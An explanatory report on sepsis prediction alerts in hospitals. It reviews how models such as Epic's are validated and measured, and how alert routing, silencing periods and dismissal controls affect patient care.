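Later studies of version 1 were consistent with the Michigan result. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Malcom reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

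In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the meta-analysis by saying that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models and that the current sepsis model has built-in localisation, Epic's term for retuning on a hospital's own data. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters for this.

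Epic is right that the old results do not apply to the new model. In the four-system study, version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and threshold. At 60% sensitivity, version 1's PPV was between 7% and 14%, about half that of version 2.

But even after all four systems had localised version 2, their thresholds ranged from 14 to 37. It is also unclear how much localisation improves performance, since Wong and colleagues had no unlocalised version for comparison. Tufts used an unlocalised version and got an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the localised models, though its patients were different.

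Duke's Sepsis Watch has performed well by this measure outside Duke. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960. Epic's model performs better in emergency departments than in other settings, so these figures do not show that Sepsis Watch would outperform it on the same patients.

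### Counting patients or counting alerts

The Michigan calculation above counts each patient once, but staff receive alerts one at a time, and the model looks much worse when each alert is counted. Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each score above the threshold within a set period. At Michigan, staff would have to evaluate eight alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any point in the stay, 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours, and 69 to find one who developed it within four hours.

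Version 1's results also depended on whether they were counted per patient or per alert. If the model alerted only once per patient, when the score first crossed the threshold, clinicians would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis. If they reevaluated patients at every alert to find sepsis occurring within the next four hours, they would need to evaluate 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

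Tuttle and colleagues compared assessing the scores by patient and hour by hour, using 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient, with six false alerts for every true one, but only 0.62 hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Part of the gap comes from a flaw in the patient-level method. The researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so most of them had little time to set off a false alert. The method also left out false alerts from earlier days in the sepsis group.

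The bias can also make a model look worse. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues applied another sepsis model to 40,132 stays in Berlin intensive care units. When they used each patient's highest score, long stays without sepsis lowered the model's measured performance, because more scores mean more chances of a high one. Comparing patients over similar lengths of time raised the AUROC by 0.08, with no change to the model.

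A hospital needs to know how many patients the software flags and misses, to judge what it could do for care, and how many alerts it sends, to judge how much work it creates.

### Choosing a definition of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues scored the same encounters against three definitions of sepsis. The hospitals trained the model on Sepsis-3, described earlier. SEP-1, the basis of US hospital quality reporting, requires organ dysfunction and at least two general signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics.

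| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time to onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the AUROC under SEP-1 and the PPV under Sepsis-3, which would give buyers too favourable a picture.

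The best definition of sepsis depends on why the hospital wants the alert. A hospital trying to improve its quality scores has good reason to use SEP-1. If the aim is to find patients who need antibiotics, Sepsis-3 includes more patients, but when checked against medical records, it identifies infection less precisely than the Adult Sepsis Event does. Testing the model against a second definition takes little work once the data are ready. If the preferred threshold changes a great deal under the second definition, the hospital should treat the model's accuracy figures as rough.

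### Alerts that come after the clinician's own suspicion

A correct alert can still be useless if the physician has already ordered antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed that this problem badly affected version 1. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement as a sign that the clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

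Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87 using every score up to discharge. The AUROC fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria, and to 0.47, no better than chance, using only those from before the clinician acted. At the hospital's threshold of 6, sensitivity fell from 79% to 38% and then to 20%. One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The model also had less information early in a stay.

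Version 2's performance drops much less. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median lead time to recognition ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems.

The results from Mass General Brigham are more mixed. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues saw no drop in AUROC when they kept only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although precision improved. This drop matters because lactate was the most common first order in the study by Kamran and colleagues. Hospitals may differ in how readily they order the test, so each should check its own figures.

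Lead time before the formal onset of sepsis is a poor substitute for this check. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians written accounts of real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Clinicians reading a case for a study are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than those on a busy ward, but an alert four hours before formal onset may still arrive after a good clinician would have acted.

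### What a silencing period changes

Without a silencing period, a patient whose score stays high could set off an alert every 15 minutes. An eight-hour period limits that to three alerts a day, without making the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that this period would substantially reduce the number of alerts at all four systems, but that PPV would stay low.

Silencing also removes true alerts along with false ones. In the Berlin data, Do and colleagues tested a four-hour silencing period at a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis. Alarms fell by about three-quarters both for patients without sepsis (from 0.55 to 0.14 an hour) and for patients with sepsis (from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour).

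An early false alert can block a later true one. Suppose the woman with pneumonia had first crossed the threshold at 10:00, when she was only dehydrated, and her nurse had reasonably dismissed the alert. With an eight-hour silencing period, the software could not alert again until 18:00, when she met the sepsis criteria. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens often. When they added an eight-hour silencing period to their hour-by-hour analysis, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. The real harm is probably smaller than that drop suggests, because a team that has responded to one correct alert hardly needs the next.

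A hospital can reduce the risk by allowing a new alert during the silencing period if the score rises sharply or passes a second, higher threshold. None of these studies tested such a rule, but a hospital can test it on its own stored scores first. It can use the same scores to compare silencing periods of four, eight and 12 hours, counting the patients whose only alert before onset falls within a silencing period.

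### Running a local validation

A silent run is the safest way to begin, as Patel and colleagues recommend. Clinicians never see the scores, so the scores cannot prompt them to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as proof of sepsis. If an older model is already sending alerts, the hospital can leave it on and run the new one silently, though the old alerts will still influence treatment.

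The hospital should first train the model on its own data and then test it on later patients. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024. Testing the model on the same patients it was trained on would make it look better than it is.

The length of the run depends on the number of sepsis cases. With 100 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 400 cases, the margin is about five points. Michigan would see 400 scored cases in roughly five weeks. A hospital with 50 encounters a day and MetroHealth's rate of sepsis would need well over a year, so it may have to accept a wider margin or pool its data with similar hospitals.

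Before looking at the results, the hospital should choose a definition of sepsis and a sign that clinicians have recognised it, such as the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick whichever definition makes the software look best. Clinicians should then read a sample of records to check that the computer has labelled them correctly. The sample should include some patients who had neither cultures nor antibiotics, since untreated sepsis can't be counted under Sepsis-3.

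The next job is a threshold table, with a row for each candidate score and columns for:

- patients with sepsis flagged before a clinician suspected it
- patients with sepsis flagged only afterwards
- patients with sepsis missed, including those with no usable score
- patients flagged without sepsis
- total alerts, with the planned silencing period applied

The hospital needs separate versions of this table for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care, and for different age groups. For each step down in threshold, it can divide the number of extra false flags by the number of extra patients found before anyone suspected sepsis. This is the same calculation as for Mass General Brigham, except that it doesn't count patients whom staff were already treating as found.

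Finally, the hospital should convert the table's figures into alerts per shift. Michigan and MetroHealth each had about 270 encounters a day during the study by Wong and colleagues. At 60% sensitivity, the model would flag about 51 new patients a day at Michigan, seven of them with sepsis, and about 14 at MetroHealth, three with sepsis. That is about 25 patients per 12-hour shift at Michigan and seven at MetroHealth, not counting repeat alerts. The load will be uneven because alerts cluster in the first hours after arrival. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with less than 3% later.

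If each bedside check takes ten minutes, checking 25 flagged patients takes more than four hours of staff time every shift, much of it in the emergency department. Staff who don't have that time will start to skip checks. A hospital that can't staff the checks should raise the threshold or begin with fewer units.

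## Deciding who receives a sepsis alert

A sepsis alert helps a patient only if someone examines her and a prescriber then orders treatment. In most hospitals a nurse examines the patient and a physician orders treatment, so an alert can fail because it went to the wrong one of them, or because each assumed the other was handling it. A hospital has to decide who must respond to the alert, how soon, and who takes over if that person doesn't respond.

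When the woman with pneumonia crosses the threshold at 14:00, the software could put a flag beside her name on the physician's patient list. It could also interrupt her nurse, notify a physician and a pharmacist together, or send her name to a nurse elsewhere in the hospital who reads the record and telephones the physician. Studies have nearly always compared each of these arrangements with no alert or past practice, so their results do not show which works best.

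### A flag on the physician's patient list

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, shows a flag on the patient list that physicians already use. The physician opens it, reviews the patient, and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. The flag doesn't interrupt other work, and the physician who answers it can order antibiotics at once. But it has no effect until someone looks at the list. If the woman's physician spends an hour with a patient in cardiac arrest, her flag goes unanswered for that hour, unless the hospital has asked a charge nurse (the nurse running the unit) to look for unanswered flags and call another doctor.

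Adams and colleagues (2022) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when confirmation came later or not at all. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) report in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* that these patients received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner.

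All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and has no group of similar patients treated without TREWS. Clinicians also don't choose at random which alerts to answer quickly, so mortality could differ between the two groups even if speed has no effect.

Suppose TREWS flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. Half have a fever and a cough, and 10% of them die. The other half have vaguer symptoms, such as confusion, and 20% of them die. Assume that the speed of a physician's response doesn't affect these death rates. Physicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for patients with obvious infections but only 40% for those with vague symptoms. Of the 600 patients whose alerts are confirmed promptly, 80 die, or 13.3%. Of the other 400, 70 die, or 17.5%. This gap of 4.2 points is larger than the one in the TREWS study, even though prompt confirmation had no effect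 on survival in this example.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, but they could adjust only for what the record captures, and it captures diagnostic clarity and staffing poorly. For this reason, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review of nine studies of AI tools in live use. The bias could also run the other way, because doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. The study is therefore good evidence that patients whose alerts get a quick answer do better, but weak evidence that installing TREWS lowers mortality.

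### An alert to the bedside nurse

COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, interrupts the nurse rather than the physician. It scores emergency department patients every hour, and a pop-up appears when the nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that sepsis treatment or tests are in progress, or that they will notify the physician immediately, and can message the physician from the alert. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues explain that they chose nurses because nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time.

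The nurse is responsible for the first response here and the physician for treatment, so the arrangement depends on the nurse notifying the physician. Nurses left only about 5.9% of alerts unanswered, in part because each nurse received an average of 1.65 a month. But when a nurse answers that they will notify the physician, the software silences the alert for 12 hours. If the woman's nurse gives that answer at 14:00 and is then called away to an emergency, the software will not prompt anyone about her again until 02:00. Boussina and colleagues describe no automatic step that alerts a second person when a nurse doesn't answer or doesn't notify the physician as promised.

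The study compared 5,065 sepsis patients seen at two emergency departments in the 705 days before the alert went live with 1,152 seen in the 145 days after. In-hospital mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The headline reduction is larger, at 1.9 points, because the study compared the 9.5% with the mortality it predicted without the alert.

To make that prediction, the researchers fitted a statistical model to monthly mortality before the launch, accounting for patients' age, other illnesses and COVID-19 status, the season, and how busy the departments were. For the five months after the launch, the model predicted mortality of 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), and observed mortality was just below that range. More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise that never happened. There was reason to expect a rise, because the alert went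 live in December and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the model was fitted to winters during the pandemic, and the researchers had no hospital without the alert for comparison.

The number of alerts is also a reason for caution. Staff received about 235 a month, while some 240 patients a month had sepsis. In earlier testing, COMPOSER's positive predictive value (PPV) was 20%. If that held in practice, only about 47 alerts a month concerned patients with sepsis, or roughly 225 over the period. Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived. For the alerts alone to explain this, they would have had to prevent nearly all the deaths expected among those 225 patients. Either the alerts were far more accurate than in testing, or much of the improvement had other causes. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the launch may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general.

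They also found that patients got antibiotics much sooner when the nurse promised to notify the physician. For an 80-year-old man with otherwise typical characteristics, their model estimates a wait of 7.7 hours from triage if the nurse promised this and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. This comparison has the same flaw as the one in the TREWS study. A patient whose nurse sees no sign of infection is probably a harder case, and would wait longer for antibiotics under any alert system. The mortality benefit was significant at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients, but not at the specialist referral centre.

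At two emergency departments of a children's hospital system, a pop-up alert to the nurse prompted clinicians to call a team together for a sepsis huddle. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares 741 children who had sepsis before the change with 1,114 who had it afterward. The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the first dose of intravenous fluid came 16.7 minutes sooner. Thirty-day mortality fell from 6% to just under 5%, but with only 97 deaths across both groups, this could easily be due to chance. As with COMPOSER, other changes over the same years may have contributed to these results.

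Software that alerted clinicians to children at high risk of septic shock showed no benefit in a randomised trial. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports results for 1,331 children with suspected sepsis at four emergency departments. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site starts without the alert and the sites switch it on one after another in random order. This lets researchers compare sites with and without the alert during the same weeks, which a before-and-after study can't do. In the alert group, 39.0% of children received antibiotics and fluid within an hour, compared with 38.9% in the control group. The groups also did not differ in time to antibiotics or in how many children went into shock.

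With 352 children in the control group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Clinicians called the alert valuable and unobtrusive and kept using it afterwards, although it had not changed how quickly they treated children. The most useful lesson for a hospital may be that staff approval is a poor substitute for measuring how clinicians respond to the alert.

### Alerts to several people at once

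Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested an alert that went to the emergency physician and a pharmacist at the same time. The physician saw a flag that did not interrupt other work, and the pharmacist received an automatic message. The pharmacist could then telephone a physician who had missed the flag, and could have the drug ready when the order came.

The trial ran at one hospital from August to December 2019 and used version 1 of the Epic model. Researchers randomly assigned individual patients to an alert group or a control group, and the software recorded alerts for the control group without showing them, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The analysis covered 598 patients with sepsis, 285 of them in the alert group. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the control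 group. Over the following 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group.

Taj and colleagues judged this trial to be at low risk of bias, and it is among the best evidence for any arrangement. But it was small and took place at a single hospital. In the observational studies of timing, the first few hours seem to matter little, so a gain of 1.6 days is more than one would expect from giving antibiotics 42 minutes sooner, and a larger trial might well find a smaller benefit. The trial also had no group in which only the physician received the alert, so we can't tell how much the pharmacist added.

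The largest trial, SCREEN, also sent its alerts to several recipients. It took place on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. Its alert used the quick SOFA score, which is positive if a patient has at least two of low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial's plan, in which the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both a nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. The charge nurse therefore knew about every alert and could follow up any that the bedside nurse missed.

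SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial too. Every two months, five more wards, chosen in random order, switched from a hidden alert to a visible one. The analysis included 29,442 patients on wards with a visible alert and 30,613 on wards with a hidden one. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was lower with the visible alert (adjusted relative risk 0.85). When a patient triggered an alert, staff who could see it were more likely to test lactate and order intravenous fluids, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024).

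This trial is the strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, because the timing of each ward's switch was random and hidden alerts identified comparable patients in the control group. However, the pandemic arrived partway through, and the hospitals used some wards for patients with COVID-19, according to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*. In a stepped-wedge trial, more wards have the alert later on, so anything else that changes mortality over time can distort the result if the statistical adjustment for time is imperfect. The alert also came with staff training, feedback and audit, so the trial tested a whole programme for finding and treating sepsis, and a hospital that installs only the alert shouldn't expect the same result.

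When an alert goes to more people, each may leave it to the others. SCREEN reduced that risk by requiring staff in two named roles to acknowledge the alert. A hospital that copies the list of recipients but not this requirement would leave out the stronger part of the design.

### A central nurse who screens and telephones

Duke University's system, Sepsis Watch, sends the alert first to a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, which attends to patients who suddenly get worse. The nurse monitors a list of high-risk patients, reads each patient's record and calls the emergency physician about those who may need treatment. The nurse is responsible for the response until the physician takes over treatment, and notices if a call goes unanswered. The physician hears about fewer false alerts, and gets each alert from a colleague who can answer questions.

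The workload is manageable if the list is short. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot at Duke, an average of 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk. At ten minutes each, these 21 patients would take three and a half hours a day, less than half the time Epic's version 2 would require at Michigan.

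There is little evidence that Sepsis Watch improves patient outcomes. When Boussina and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they knew of no published results on patient outcomes. The best evidence for using a central nurse comes from a system that predicts deterioration of any kind, not only sepsis. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied it at 19 hospitals in one US health system, where trained nurses at a remote site reviewed hourly risk scores and called the local rapid response team when they were concerned.

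Because the hospitals adopted the system one after another, the study could compare 15,487 hospital stays that triggered an alert where the programme was running with 28,462 that would have triggered one where it had not yet started. Mortality within 30 days of the alert was lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. The main weakness is that the hospitals did not adopt the system in random order. Taj and colleagues noted that those with better technology or better-staffed response teams may have gone first, and rated the study at moderate risk of bias.

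A hospital can also leave out the central nurse and have the software call the rapid response team directly. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that did this, based on Epic's general deterioration score. Fewer inpatients died after the alert was introduced, but the team had more calls to attend. A central nurse mainly helps by filtering those calls, which matters most at a hospital whose response team already has little spare capacity.

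### Is it the model or the workflow?

Most of these studies introduced a model and a new way of working at the same time, then compared the combination with having neither. A buyer who credits the software with the whole benefit may pay for a better model when improving how staff respond to alerts would have helped more.

To measure the model's own contribution, researchers need to give both groups an alert and change only how the software generates it. Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) came closest to this in a trial at a teaching hospital in Thailand. They assigned emergency department shifts to either a machine-learning alert on a shared staff display or a conventional rule-based alert, and analysed 574 patients with sepsis. With the machine-learning alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60.1% with the conventional alert. Within three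 hours, the figures were 94.5% and 89.0%.

These differences are statistically significant, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. Taj and colleagues recorded some concerns about bias because staff knew which alert they had and the two groups were unequal in size. The department was already very fast by most hospitals' standards. No one person is responsible for an alert on a shared display, so the arrangement probably depends on a small department where staff can see one another.

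Ostermayer and colleagues (2025) compared version 1 of the Epic model with a simpler rule in two US county emergency departments and found no significant difference in time to antibiotics. This result casts doubt on the assumption that replacing a rule with a more complex model is enough to speed up treatment. It doesn't prove that the two are equal or show that either is better than no alert.

Tarabichi and colleagues tested the same version of Epic's model in a trial where a pharmacist also received the alert. Patients received antibiotics 42 minutes sooner than with no alert, even though the model performed poorly in most accuracy studies. In SCREEN, alerts based on a three-item rule that needs no machine learning lowered mortality. Both results suggest that the response to an alert matters a great deal, although neither study tested a better model in the same workflow.

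A study by Gallo and colleagues isolates the effect of the response to another deterioration alert more clearly. At the hospital they studied, a score above a set threshold prompted a nurse and a physician to hold a huddle. They compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. Because the two groups had almost the same predicted risk, a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold most likely came from the alert and the huddle. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*. The result applies only to patients near the threshold and is not specific to sepsis.

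Comparing products can't settle who should receive a sepsis alert. TREWS has better published outcomes than version 1 of Epic's model, and its developers worked closely with nurses and intensive care doctors. But the two systems also differ in their training data, what they predict, and the hospitals that used them, so no single cause explains TREWS's better outcomes, as *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* acknowledges.

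Pooling the studies does not help much in deciding who should receive a sepsis alert. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found a risk ratio for death of 0.78 with electronic alerts. Hospitals followed each element of the treatment bundle more often with an alert system, and for most elements the result was similar for electronic and non-electronic alerts. The adherence studies measured time from different points, including arrival, triage and the alert itself.

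The evidence supports putting at least as much effort into how staff respond to alerts as into the choice of model. Accuracy still matters, because frequent false alerts use up the time staff need to respond.

### Choosing an arrangement

Two trials at Columbia University should help to settle who ought to receive a sepsis alert. They randomly assigned patients to have an alert sent to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. The alert fires on general signs of inflammation. One trial enrolled 25,668 emergency patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* lists 12,284 ward patients in the other. The emergency department trial finished in July 2024, according to BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting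 for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*. Both trials are complete, but the registry entries give no results.

Until those results appear, a hospital has to choose mainly by its staffing. The following are reasonable starting points.

| Setting | Who answers first | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Busy emergency department | Bedside nurse | Charge nurse, who calls the physician |
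| Emergency department with a pharmacist on duty | Physician | Pharmacist, who telephones the physician |
| Ward during the day | Bedside nurse, with a physician who must also acknowledge | Charge nurse |
| Large hospital, or several hospitals sharing staff | Central nurse | Rapid response team |
| Small hospital at night | Bedside nurse | On-call physician, by telephone |

A flag on the patient list suits units where one physician is clearly responsible for each patient and checks the list throughout the shift. It works poorly on a ward at night, when one doctor may cover many patients and rarely sit at a computer. A central nurse makes most sense when the alert has a low PPV and the hospital is large enough to keep the nurse busy, or when several small hospitals can share one. The nurse's salary is a continuing cost, so a hospital should first use its silent run to estimate how many alerts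 the nurse would review.

COMPOSER and both Columbia trials use pop-ups that appear only when someone opens the chart. If the woman's nurse has no reason to open her chart between 14:00 and 16:00, nobody sees the alert for two hours. A hospital can avoid this delay by also sending a message to the nurse's phone if the pop-up hasn't appeared within a few minutes.

The time limits should leave enough time to examine the patient and place an order within the one-hour target for septic shock and probable sepsis. A hospital might require the nurse to see the patient within 15 minutes of the alert and the physician to decide within 30. If nobody has acknowledged the alert after 15 minutes, it should go automatically to the person in the last column of the table. No trial has tested these intervals, so a hospital should adjust them once it knows how long its staff take.

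The software should also check that treatment follows. Leisman, Deng and colleagues tested this at a specialist referral hospital in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*. They studied patients whose clinicians had acknowledged an alert and agreed that sepsis was likely. If a patient was at risk of missing the three-hour treatment deadline, the system paged the clinicians. The hospital turned paging on and off in alternate weeks. Staff delivered the full treatment bundle on time to 22.7% of the 670 patients with paging and 17.1% of the 707 without.

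Mortality was almost identical, at 8.4% and 8.3%, but a trial of this size could not rule out a difference of two or three percentage points in either direction. Even after a clinician had agreed that a patient probably had sepsis, most of the at-risk patients in both groups did not get the whole bundle in time. The system should therefore keep an alert open after a clinician acknowledges it, until someone orders treatment or records why the patient doesn't need it.

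A hospital with several units can test its own arrangement with little extra work. If it already plans to introduce the alert unit by unit, it can randomize the order and record alerts without showing them to staff on the units still waiting, as SCREEN did. This gives it a fair comparison group, which COMPOSER's developers lacked. It could also send alerts to the nurse alone on some units and to both the nurse and physician on others, then compare how long patients wait for treatment.

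## Designing the controls for overriding an alert

A clinician who disagrees with a sepsis alert should be able to dismiss it in a few seconds. Some dismissals will be mistakes, so the software needs a way to repeat the alert. A hospital has to decide how easily staff can dismiss an alert, how long the dismissal lasts, and what triggers the alert again.

### How often clinicians dismiss a true alert

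The most detailed record of how clinicians respond to sepsis alerts comes from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system that puts a flag on the patient list. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed 469,419 encounters at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. The software flagged 31,591 of them, including 82% of those with sepsis. Physicians and other prescribers evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* gives matching figures for the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

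Clinicians dismissed about 17,600 TREWS alerts. About 2,200 of these, or one in eight, were for patients whom the researchers later identified as having sepsis. Most dismissals were therefore right, but a patient with a dismissed alert was still about six times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient screened.

Henry and colleagues then looked more closely at wrong dismissals. They included only patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, whose clinician answered within three hours, and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these 2,463 alerts, or 29%, according to the 2021 preprint. The table gives the adjusted risk ratios, where a figure above 1 means clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert.

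| Factor | Risk ratio for dismissal (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Patient over 70 | 0.69 (0.60–0.75) |
| At most one of: raised lactate, abnormal white cell count, abnormal temperature | 1.28 (1.06–1.45) |
| Severity of acute illness above the median | 1.46 (1.28–1.66) |
| Alert between 15:00 and 23:00 | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| Alert between 23:00 and 07:00 | 1.19 (1.07–1.36) |
| Clinician works in the emergency department | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
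| Clinician answered another alert in the past 30 days | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |

The result for severity is the most worrying, because other serious illnesses can mask sepsis and a delay is most dangerous for severely ill patients. The result for shifts is weaker. The adjusted ratio was also slightly above 1 for the day shift, which is hard to interpret because the three shifts cover the whole day. In the unadjusted figures, only night alerts had a significantly higher risk of dismissal.

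Emergency clinicians and recent users of the alert dismissed far fewer true alerts. This part of the study covered only patients with sepsis, so it can't show whether those clinicians judged alerts better or confirmed more of them.

Some of the 712 dismissals may have been reasonable at the time, since sepsis can develop after a doctor has examined the patient. The researchers included only patients who received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. This excluded patients with sepsis who waited longer for antibiotics, so the study leaves out what may have been the most harmful dismissals.

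A dismissal should lapse after a set time or when important new evidence arrives, because it is a judgement about the evidence at one moment. Reassessing every patient with a dismissed TREWS alert would have meant about eight reassessments for each patient with sepsis. The yield is about the same among patients flagged by Epic's version 2 at Michigan. The real gain would be smaller, because clinicians reconsider many of these patients without a prompt. Henry and colleagues did not test dismissals that lapse, so this recommendation is an inference from their figures.

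### What the screen should offer

The TREWS page let a clinician confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrived. It also listed the measurements used in the score and starred the most important ones. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed hospital. The clinicians had little time to explore features such as the stars, and did not think that understanding the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They relied much more on examining the patient.

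The top of the screen should help the clinician examine and treat the patient. It should show which readings are new and when staff took them, which results are missing, and which tests and antibiotics the patient has had. If someone dismissed an earlier alert, the screen should show when and why. A hospital worried about over-reliance could also have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the score.

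Four choices cover most situations.

| Choice | Next action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis likely | Open the orders | The alert stays open until someone orders treatment or records why the patient doesn't need it |
| Not sepsis | Pick a reason | The alert closes, but returns after four hours or when new evidence arrives |
| Not sure yet | Pick a time, up to two hours ahead | The alert returns at that time |
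| Pass to a colleague | Pick a name | The alert stays with the sender until the colleague accepts it |

Each choice takes two actions. If confirming took eight and dismissing took one, a tired doctor would have a reason unrelated to the patient to dismiss the alert. Henry and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for dismissals on later shifts, that staff may have felt dismissing was quicker than evaluating the patient and completing the documentation.

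Some evidence suggests that clinicians would use the option to postpone. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, which offered "remind me next visit". Clinicians chose this 182 times in 1,243 alerts, and only 18 of those 182 involved repeated postponement. In their comments on overrides, some clinicians said the decision belonged to another physician, which is a good reason to let them pass the alert on. Visits for blood pressure may be months apart, but a postponed sepsis alert has to return within hours.

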